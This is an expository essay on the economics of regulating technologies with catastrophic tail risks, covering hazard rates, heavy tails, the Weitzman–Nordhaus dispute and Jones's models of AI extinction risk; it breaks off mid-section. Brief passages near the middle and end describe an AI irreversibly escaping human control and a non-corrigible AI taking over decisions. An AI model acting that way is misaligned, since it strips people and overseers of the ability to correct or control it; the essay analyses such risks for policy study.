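# Regulating transformative technologies under extreme tail risks

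## What the regulator must decide, and the terms needed

Some technologies offer large gains but also carry a small chance of irreversible disaster. The usual examples are nuclear reactors, laboratory work on dangerous viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most product regulation works by correcting mistakes. When a car turns out to have faulty brakes, for example, the maker recalls it and the next safety rule is better. This method fails if the first serious mistake can't be corrected, and economists, lawyers and risk analysts have tried to work out what should replace it.

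*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a simple model of the decision. An economy runs on an old technology and can switch, industry by industry, to a new one under which output grows faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will have many harmful uses, and some industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. The firms that adopt it would bear only part of any damage, so a regulator has to choose before knowing how harmful the technology is, partly on behalf of people whom the firms have little reason to consider.

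Refusing a technology has drawbacks too. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, the risk analyst Seth Baum (2014) describes an extreme form of this choice, in which society must either use a technology whose failure civilisation might not survive or go on without it. He argues that the right choice depends partly on how bad life without the technology would be. A world suffering badly from global warming has more reason to try a risky way of cooling the planet than a comfortable world does. Rules can also do harm. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulations, like technologies, as having both benefits and risks, and warns that firms may evade them.

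### The choices

Baum's dilemma has two branches, but a regulator usually has more options than that.

- Allow the technology and deal with harms as they appear. This is how governments treat most inventions, and it suits harms that are small and repairable.
- Delay it, until a fixed date or until some evidence arrives. Acemoglu and Lensman favour a gradual version, in which industries adopt one after another while society learns.
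- Tax its development or use, so that the firm's costs come closer to the costs it imposes on everyone.
- Make firms liable, so that they pay for harm after it happens. The threat weakens if a disaster would cost more than the firm owns, a condition lawyers call judgment-proofness, or if the firm expects a government bailout. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds both problems among the distortions that insurance might correct, given a carefully designed mandate (he works for a company that insures AI).
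- Cap it, by fixing a level of development that nobody may pass. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, make the case for such a hard cap. The same two economists also propose, in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a cap on how fast a technology may scale up.
- Stop it altogether.

These shade into one another. A ban is a cap set at zero, and a delay is a ban with an end date.

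A regulator can also stop *development*, the making of more capable versions of a technology, or slow *adoption*, the spread of versions that already exist, and can do either without the other. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, includes a temporary pause during which AI companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. This would stop development, but adoption would continue and might speed up, because customers would get the computing power previously used for research. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, suggests that if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, companies should have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into spreading existing AI more widely. A ban on AI in schools would slow adoption but leave AI companies free to develop more capable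 versions.

Which of these measures helps depends on where the danger comes from. Limits on a virus's commercial use, for example, would not stop it from escaping from a laboratory freezer. And if hospitals and power grids already depend on a system with a hidden flaw, halting research would not protect them.

Development and adoption are also hard to undo for different reasons. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible because knowledge persists. People who have learned to build a bomb, for example, will still know how. Acemoglu and Lensman worry that habits and institutions make adoption hard to reverse. They suggest that once chatbots are part of secondary education, schools may find it impossible to remove them, even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

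### Counting the losses

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost $100 billion, its expected loss is $100 million a year.

That accident is a *tail risk*, a low-probability outcome whose harm is far larger than that of ordinary failures. A second plant that has ten mishaps a year at $10 million each has the same expected annual loss of $100 million. After twenty years, an inspector would have about two hundred mishaps to study at the second plant and, with a probability of 98 percent, none at the first. She could easily conclude that the first plant is safer.

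The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), gives two reasons for special precautions against worst cases. The first is this kind of neglect, because people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. The second is the difference between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The sum above was easy because it used a figure of 1 in 1,000, but there may be no such figure for a new technology.

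An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides, like factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of firms that deploy AI despite the danger of cyberattack, puts the gap between private and social interest in one line:

W = π − e · p · L

Here W is society's gain, π the firm's profit, p the probability of a breach, L the loss it causes, and e the weight of the loss that falls on outsiders. Suppose the profit is $10 million, the chance of a breach is 1 percent, and outsiders would lose $2 billion. Their expected loss is $20 million. The firm goes ahead because it gains $10 million, but society as a whole is $10 million worse off in expectation.

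Someone who maximised W instead of π would refuse. Economists call this person the *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts all of society's gains and losses. No government fits this description, but the planner is a useful benchmark, and the case for regulation usually starts from the difference between what the planner would choose and what firms choose. Externalities are one source of that difference, but Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a developer may also be less risk-averse than society, or may stand to collect an outsized share of the gains if the technology works.

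The planner still has to compare losses at different dates. The *discount rate* is the rate at which a decision-maker marks down future gains and losses because of their timing. $100 of damage fifty years away counts as about $23 today at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and about $61 at 1 percent. The rate matters most for damage that never ends. A harm of $1 billion a year, forever, has a present value of about $33 billion at 3 percent and $100 billion at 1 percent.

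To discuss permanent damage, a regulator needs the term *irreversibility*, which means the inability to return to the earlier state once someone has developed or adopted a technology. One example is a drained wetland that no later owner can restore. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, and he distinguishes two narrower meanings. The first concerns flexibility, which a precaution taken now preserves by keeping choices open for a future in which people may know more. The second concerns losses of a distinctive kind, which nothing could properly replace.

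Irreversible and catastrophic are different properties. The drained wetland may be a small loss, though a permanent one, while a deep recession does great damage and then passes. The hardest cases for a regulator are both irreversible and catastrophic.

### Danger that accumulates

A yearly probability treats the year as a single trial. Many dangers are continuous, and the useful measure for them is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If a reactor with a hazard rate of 1 percent a month has not melted down by the start of a month, it has a 1 percent chance of melting down during that month.

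Gan (2026) works through this case for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Monthly hazards add up, so twelve months at 0.01 give a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), where e ≈ 2.718. With H = 0.12, this is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a disaster can happen in December only if none happened from January to November.

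At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the same formula gives about a 45 percent chance of disaster over five years and about 70 percent over ten. The chance also rises with the number of operators. The AI Futures Project uses 1 percent a month as its example of a limit on the existential risk that each AI company may run. If three companies all operated at that limit, and their risks were independent, the combined hazard would be 3 percent a month, or about a 30 percent chance of disaster within a year.

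All of this assumes a constant hazard, but the rate may fall as engineers learn or rise as the technology grows more powerful. The sum must then use each month's own rate.

### What five quiet stages teach

A regulator who does not know how hazardous a technology is can still learn from watching its development, even when no harm appears, as is common. Suppose that a new technology is harmful with probability 0.1. If it is harmful, each stage of development raises an alarm with probability 0.2. If it is harmless, no stage raises an alarm. After five stages without an alarm, how worried should the regulator still be?

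It helps to picture 1,000 such technologies, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are not. At each stage a fifth of the harmful ones still hidden give themselves away, and four fifths stay hidden. After five stages the fraction still hidden is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.33. So roughly 33 harmful technologies remain among the quiet ones, alongside all 900 harmless ones, and the chance that any given quiet technology is harmful is 33 out of 933, about 3.5 percent. This revision of a probability in the light of evidence is *belief updating*, and the rule behind it is Bayes's rule:

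(0.1 × 0.8⁵) / (0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.035

Five stages without bad news justify lowering the probability that the technology is harmful from 10 percent to 3.5 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman summarise this principle as "no news is good news". But a harmful technology would have gone undetected through all five stages a third of the time, so the absence of bad news is far from proof of safety.

The fall also depends on the 0.2, which may be the number people know least about when a technology is new. If a harmful technology shows signs of harm with probability 0.05 per stage, five stages without such signs lower the chance of harm only to about 8 percent. If the signs appear only at full scale, the five stages provide no information, and the chance stays at 10 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat this ignorance as the regulator's central difficulty, because often nobody can say in advance what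 developers will learn, how quickly, or whether they can learn it at all.

Even with a correct belief of 3.5 percent, the right decision depends on how large the damage could be and who bears it. Suppose the possible damage grows by a quarter at each stage. After five stages it has roughly tripled, and the expected loss is slightly higher than at the start, although the technology looks much safer. A developer who bears a tenth of the harm will weigh a 3.5 percent chance as a planner would weigh 0.35 percent, and so may continue when society would prefer to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a belief that leads to this disagreement *weak optimism*. They expect it where harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology.

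### Three dangers

A reactor meltdown can force communities off their land. Near Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011, about 309 square kilometres were still closed to habitation in December 2025, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. The government has advanced much of the money for cleanup and compensation. The Associated Press (2022) put this funding at more than 10 trillion yen and reported that the operator's repayments were running late. In the United States, operators share a liability pool of just over $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Congress decides on any relief beyond that, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that the law does not specify where the money would come from.

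If research started a pandemic, the deaths would be the most obvious irreversible loss, and the pathogen might also circulate among humans permanently. Most victims would have no connection with the laboratory, and many would live in countries whose governments had no say over its work. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, cites COVID-19 to show how harmful it is to overlook catastrophic tail events. A comparable outbreak would cost far more than any research institute could pay.

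The AI catastrophe that Gan models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. It would harm everyone, including people not yet born, and compensation would mean little if the courts and governments that might order it had also lost their power. The likelihood of such a catastrophe is deeply disputed. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100.

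## What heavy tails do to cost-benefit analysis

When experts' estimates of a probability differ by a factor of 100, the expected losses calculated from them differ by the same factor. A regulator using *cost-benefit analysis* adds up the expected gains and losses of a rule and adopts it if the gains are larger. This analysis normally gets better as the record of accidents gets longer, but for some kinds of loss it improves very slowly, and according to one well-known argument from climate economics it can break down altogether.

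### Power-law losses

Human height has thin tails. About 95 percent of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and the tallest person on record was 8 ft 11. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) contrasts this with American share prices, which between 1871 and 2021 rose by 50.3 percent in their best month and fell by 26.4 percent in their worst. If monthly changes had followed a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and spread, the largest rise would have been about 16 percent and the largest fall about 15 percent.

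The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the *power law*:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here X is the loss from an event, m is the smallest loss the formula covers, and a is the tail exponent. The formula gives the chance that the loss exceeds x. Doubling x divides that chance by four if a = 2 but only by two if a = 1, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

We can find the average loss by sorting events into bands with losses of m to 2m, 2m to 4m, 4m to 8m and so on. At a = 2, the first band contributes m to the average, the second m/2 and the third m/4, and the total approaches 2m. At a = 1, each band is half as likely as the last but its losses are twice as large, so every band contributes the same amount (about 0.69m). Since there are infinitely many bands, the average is infinite. It is also infinite below a = 1, where each band contributes more than the last. Above a = 1, the average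 is am/(a − 1), and the worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the expected loss.

| Exponent a | Average loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1 percent of events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5m | 5% |
| 2 | 2m | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 22% |
| 1.2 | 6m | 46% |
| 1 or less | infinite | undefined |

Suppose a = 1.2 and an inspector has a record of fifty accidents. There is about a 60 percent chance that it includes none of the worst 1 percent, which carry nearly half of the expected loss. She can try to estimate a from the ordinary accidents and extrapolate, but then she is assuming that the same law holds for events larger than any she has seen. (Estimates of a for nuclear accidents and epidemics come later, with the history of those fields.)

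Real losses have a ceiling because they can't exceed the total value of what can be lost. This ceiling makes the average loss finite, but the average may depend heavily on where the ceiling is. At a = 0.5, for example, raising an already high ceiling a hundredfold makes the average loss about ten times larger.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, used heavy tails to ask how much a society should give up to protect its future. His result, which he called the *dismal theorem*, has three main premises.

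Weitzman's first premise is that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. He sets today's consumption at 1 and calls consumption about two centuries from now C, after subtracting the damage from climate change. He works with the natural logarithm of C, which measures proportional changes, so halving consumption lowers ln C by 0.69 whatever the starting level. Suppose that ln C follows a bell curve. If economists knew the curve's standard deviation, which measures the spread, a collapse would still be possible, but the probability of ever deeper collapses would fall so fast that the calculation would give a finite answer.

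The second premise is that people learn about this spread from a limited number of observations, which Weitzman loosely interprets as the findings of scientific studies. A limited sample leaves some chance that the true spread is much larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a *Student-t distribution*, which looks almost the same in the middle but has power-law tails. More studies or stronger prior knowledge make the tails fall off faster, but no finite number of studies makes them thin. Weitzman shows that this also holds for many other starting distributions.

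The third premise concerns *marginal utility*, the value of one more unit of consumption. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A standard formula sets marginal utility at C^(−η), where C is consumption and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone who has lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99 percent. As consumption approaches zero, marginal utility rises without bound.

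Weitzman then asks how much consumption people today should give up to provide one more certain unit in the future. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average of C^(−η), to which each outcome contributes its probability times its marginal utility. Suppose the probability density of ln C falls off as the tenth power of |ln C|. Between ln C = −10 and ln C = −20, the density shrinks about a thousandfold, while marginal utility at η = 2 grows by a factor of about 485 million. As consumption gets closer to zero, marginal utility continues to grow faster than the density shrinks, so the average is infinite.

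A higher discount rate doesn't make an infinite expected loss finite, because it only multiplies the loss by a smaller positive number. Weitzman therefore thought that economists' debate over the right discount rate for climate policy might matter less than the tail.

### The dispute over the infinity

The third premise is an obvious one to challenge. A society with ln C = −10 consumes about 0.005 percent of what it does today, so everyone in it would be dead. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^20, or far smaller. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

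People put a finite value on survival, since, as Phillips-Robins points out, they accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. He cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. At that value, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of $600,000, which any government could afford. If marginal utility has an upper bound, its expected value is finite however heavy the tail is. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one if it puts more probability on outcomes that are very bad but short of the worst.

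Weitzman agreed that the model needed a bound and added a minimum level of consumption, which represents the death of the society. He derived this minimum from a parameter, λ (lambda), that acts as the value of a statistical life. He takes λ = 100 as a rough figure for an individual, who would then want about 1 percent more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The figure for a whole civilisation is presumably higher, but nobody knows by how much. In his example, if λ is 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 percent, society should be willing to pay up to 83 percent of its consumption to remove the danger. At the same probability, the figure is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000.

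That sensitivity is the main point of his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Bounding utility or cutting off the tail easily removes the infinity, but the underlying problem remains, because the recommended spending then depends on exactly where one puts the bound, and nobody knows the right value. The reply is strong for dangers that threaten a whole society. It has much less force where something else limits the damage, as Weitzman himself says is the case in most cost-benefit analyses.

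The tail itself is also disputed. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the critique to which Weitzman was replying, Nordhaus (2009) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In the climate case, Weitzman had assumed about a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He started from 22 published studies, added a rough allowance for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, and admitted that the results were extremely crude. Nordhaus objects that averaging the upper percentiles of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because combining independent studies should narrow the range. In his 2010 paper, he also uses an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years to argue for cutting off the distribution at about 12°C per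 doubling. Weitzman had already answered part of this. He would still find the figures disturbing if the 5 percent were 2 percent, and limiting the temperature would not put a limit on harm, because nobody knows how much damage 10°C would do.

Nordhaus then looked for heavy tails in economic history. He collected changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all of these falls and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Nordhaus calculates that with an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He concludes that nobody has yet found a real case of the theorem's extreme result.

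These data are useful, but they describe a different kind of event. A country ruined by civil war can still receive food and loans from abroad, and its people can leave. Neither would be possible after a worldwide collapse. Nordhaus also fits a power law to the level of consumption, while Weitzman's model applies one to its logarithm. This difference matters a lot because a power law in the level corresponds to exponential decline in the logarithm. Marginal utility then does not necessarily rise faster than probability falls as consumption approaches zero. Whether it does depends on η and the exponent.

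Another objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, they should not affect the asteroid budget, however bad they would be. Nordhaus suggests a test, using the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. A regulator writes the code for the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. If the required distance from the fault levels off, cost-benefit analysis still works, though rare events may matter a great deal. Nordhaus calls this *weak tail dominance*. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and beyond, there is no best policy, which is *strong tail dominance*. A regulator can run this test on her own model without first settling the argument about infinity, and it seems the most practical result of the exchange.

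Weitzman's final argument, about the burden of proof, is that a policymaker who gives equal credence to his heavy-tailed model and a critic's thin-tailed one should lean towards his. He thinks wrongly dismissing the heavy tail would do much more harm than wrongly accepting it. He compares her to a homeowner who hears from one expert that fire insurance is unnecessary and from another that it's essential. The economist John Quiggin similarly points out in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018) that the UN's climate panel describes outcomes with a probability below 5 percent as "extremely unlikely", and that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely in that sense.

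Weitzman's argument would apply to any disaster that somebody can describe, and Nordhaus complained that it would leave society paralysed with anxiety. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates, and that climate change especially worried him. His earlier paper had ranked a few by how much is known about them. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions. He worried less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless mutations, most of which failed. He admitted that the ranking might be little more than raw intuition. He also listed pandemics and runaway computer systems but didn't examine them. His reasoning about crops doesn't apply to a virus that researchers have deliberately made more transmissible.

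Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their dispute suggests. Weitzman wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, provided that economists tried many assumptions about extremes and admitted when their results depended heavily on those assumptions. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, found no universal rule for when the method applies.

### Several catastrophes at once

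Cost-benefit analysis can also go wrong when the numbers are finite. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) show that when society faces several possible catastrophes, it can be a mistake to avert every one that passes its own cost-benefit test. Each test assesses one project in isolation, but projects on this scale make society noticeably poorer, so paying for one makes paying for the next a greater sacrifice.

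Here is their method with some round numbers. Suppose there are five possible catastrophes. Society would give up 20 percent of its consumption, permanently, to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15 percent. All five pass the test. With η = 2, their model gives the share of consumption w that society would pay to avert n of them as

1/(1 − w) = 1 + 0.25n

For n = 5 this gives w = 55.6 percent, far below the 100 percent obtained by adding five separate answers. Five successive cuts of 15 percent cost 1 − 0.85⁵, which is also about 55.6 percent but slightly more than w, so averting all five leaves society marginally worse off than averting none. The best plan is to avert two, which is worth 33 percent of consumption and costs 28 percent.

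The problem disappears when projects are cheap. If averting each catastrophe were worth 1.2 percent and cost 1 percent, society should avert all five. The problem matters when precautions are a large part of the economy. Agencies that each analyze their own project would then miss the error, because it only shows up when someone considers all the projects together.

### Maximin and precaution

Some lawyers think regulators should use a different rule when probabilities are this uncertain. One candidate is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends it for AI. He thinks policymakers should not wait for better estimates before acting when a technology carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify.

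Phillips-Robins thinks maximin is far too cautious. He imagines a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years, with a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term harm affecting millions. Maximin rejects the drug. In other cases it gives no guidance, he argues, because no available policy rules out the worst case. Nothing a government does about pandemics brings the chance of a terrible one to zero, so on a strict reading all its options tie. (Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument for a hard cap, covered later, uses worst cases in a more limited way.)

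Under the *precautionary principle*, regulators should act against serious threats before they have firm evidence of how likely the threats are. Sunstein's narrower version, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, calls for special precautions against catastrophic worst cases, even if regulators can't reliably judge their probability. One of his reasons is that governments tend to put off precautions whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

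Sunstein also made the best-known objection to broad versions of the precautionary principle, which is that inaction has risks too. Research on novel pathogens might start a pandemic, but it might also produce the tools to stop one, so a principle that forbids all serious risks would forbid both the research and a ban on it.

The usual reply is to apply the principle only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility. Phillips-Robins answers that setting a threshold requires probabilities, and that a regulator who has probabilities might as well do the cost-benefit analysis. That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because judging that a danger is more likely than 1 in 1,000 requires much less knowledge than estimating the probability of every outcome. But the threshold doesn't help with pathogen research if both dangers pass it, because someone still has to compare them.

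A lot therefore depends on whether usable probabilities exist. Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for some questions, such as the price of copper in twenty years. The economist Milton Friedman replied that people act as if they had assigned them. Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman, arguing that a regulator, unlike a gambler, can't decline the bet, since doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

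This is true, but we can infer less from choices than he suggests. If a regulator refuses to spend $1 billion on something that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss, she is acting as if the loss had less than a 0.1 percent chance of happening. We can't tell from her refusal whether she thinks the chance is 0.05 percent or one in a billion. Tokson argues that AI experts *can* estimate the risk of extinction, by multiplying the chances of each step and drawing on precedents such as invasive species. If those estimates are good enough to act on, it's unclear why a regulator should use a rule that ignores them. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, which is a cost-benefit judgement.

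Phillips-Robins doesn't want regulators to rely on numbers alone either. He worries about *fanaticism*, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, a naive calculation would have justified banning accelerators. One remedy is to treat extravagant claims with more scepticism. Suppose the benefits of past projects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a new project has a claimed benefit of X, with an error as large as X. Bayes's rule then gives an expected benefit of X/(1 + X²). The expected benefit is 0.5 for a claim of 1, but only about 0.1 for a claim of 10.

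Weitzman reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that vaguer tail probabilities deserve more attention. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a bell-curve prior of known width rules out giant effects almost entirely, while Weitzman's prior leaves them open. So a regulator has to decide whether a technology could have effects far outside past experience, and the record of ordinary projects offers little evidence about that.

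Phillips-Robins would have agencies start with a cost-benefit analysis that includes heavy tails, then ask for a plausible case in words whenever the result depends on small chances of huge losses. Kolt would have analyses of AI rules give more weight to worst-case outcomes.

American agencies follow Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, when they conduct cost-benefit analyses. In 2022 Phillips-Robins proposed adding an explicit discussion of catastrophic and existential risks to the circular. The office published a revised version in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed it to reinstate the 2003 version, which Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. The circular covers only formal rulemaking, so it doesn't apply to many decisions that affect catastrophic risks, including guidelines on funding for dangerous pathogen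 research.

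## How much risk of extinction faster growth could justify

Weitzman and Nordhaus treated catastrophe as something a society pays to avoid. Advanced AI is a more awkward case, because the same systems that might kill everyone might also make people much richer if they survive. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction that gain would justify.

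### When to switch the AI off

Suppose society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up". To keep the model simple, he has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever. The planner should keep the AI running as long as

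δ · v(c) ≤ g

Here g is the growth from another year of using AI, δ is the chance that this use causes extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. At the start, δ is 1 percent and g is 10 percent, so another year of AI brings an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption and a gain of 10 percent.

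But v rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on η, the measure of risk aversion from the last section. At η = 1, known as *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v rises slowly. At η = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and v rises almost in proportion to consumption.

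| Risk aversion η | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk of extinction is 2 percent a year, the first year of AI brings a loss of 12 percent and a gain of 10 percent, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of η in the table. Doubling the risk, which is a made-up number, reduces the logarithmic planner's use of AI from forty years to zero.

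Rich and poor people would also disagree. At η = 2, Jones's formula gives v = 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and v = 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person would want to run the AI even at a 2 percent annual risk of extinction, while the richer one would refuse at 1 percent. They can't each choose their own level of risk, because extinction would kill them both.

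### An all-or-nothing offer

A simpler gamble shows why η matters so much. The sums here are not in Jones's paper, though they use his value of life. An AI will either multiply everyone's consumption by 55 or kill everyone, and society must accept or refuse. Give death a utility of 0 and life today a utility of 6. With logarithmic utility, life after a successful gamble is worth

6 + ln 55 ≈ 10.0

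Society should accept if the chance of survival times 10 is at least 6, so it can tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent. (This is higher than the 33 percent in the table because a planner who can stop at any time stops while the bargain is still a good one. At 40 percent the whole gain has gone.) With η = 2, the better life is worth

7 − 1/55 ≈ 6.98

and the most society should tolerate is 1 − 6/6.98, or about 14 percent.

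When η = 2, utility approaches an upper bound of 7 as consumption grows, so even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 1 in 7. Logarithmic utility is unbounded and would justify an 80 percent chance of extinction if surviving meant consumption about 26 billion times higher.

Jones finds the logarithmic result unappealing and notes that most economists who study these questions assume η above 1. That assumption seems right for wealth that buys more of the same things. But economists estimate η from people's choices at familiar incomes, and nobody has observed the choices of people 55 times as rich as today's Americans.

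### If AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, the danger comes only once, when society adopts the AI. He calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite. In some versions, AI also produces cures that halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

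| Risk aversion η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

In this case, at η = 2, infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of about 1 in 14, half the figure from the all-or-nothing offer. The figure is lower because people who refuse this gamble still get richer, at 2 percent a year.

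Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. He discounts the future at 1 percent a year, and the death rate adds another 1 percent. At a combined 2 percent, a constant benefit of one unit a year is worth 50 units today. Halving the death rate cuts the combined rate to 1.5 percent and raises that value to about 67. Even without extra growth, a planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of extinction in exchange for this improvement.

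This is the paper's best argument for gambling, but it compares adopting a dangerous AI now with never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and to do this calculation only when the risk can't be reduced any further.

### How much to spend on prevention

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. American agencies use a *value of a statistical life* of about $10 million. They infer such figures from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, such as $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

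Whether society should spend so much depends on how far the spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. No amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With η = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,000 a year per American. This would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

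The best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if only a fifth of the risk is removable. It rises to 29.5 percent if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present population. More effective spending can lower the best level. If a year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best level is 12.5 percent, because less spending is then enough to achieve most of the possible reduction in risk.

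Jones also gives a rule of thumb: the first dollar isn't worth spending if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The product is 3 in the baseline and would be 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

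Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the rest. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose. He drew the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent, which gives it a 95 percent chance of exceeding 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would reject that range and therefore the average. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

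### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more pessimistic about developing AI at all. They study *transformative AI*, meaning machines that outperform people at every economically valuable task, and divide the future by four questions. Does such AI arrive (probability p₁)? If so, does it take over the important decisions (p₂)? If it does, do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃)? And if they don't, is it *non-corrigible*, so that it can't adjust its goals when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄)? The last two questions give two routes to disaster:

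p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

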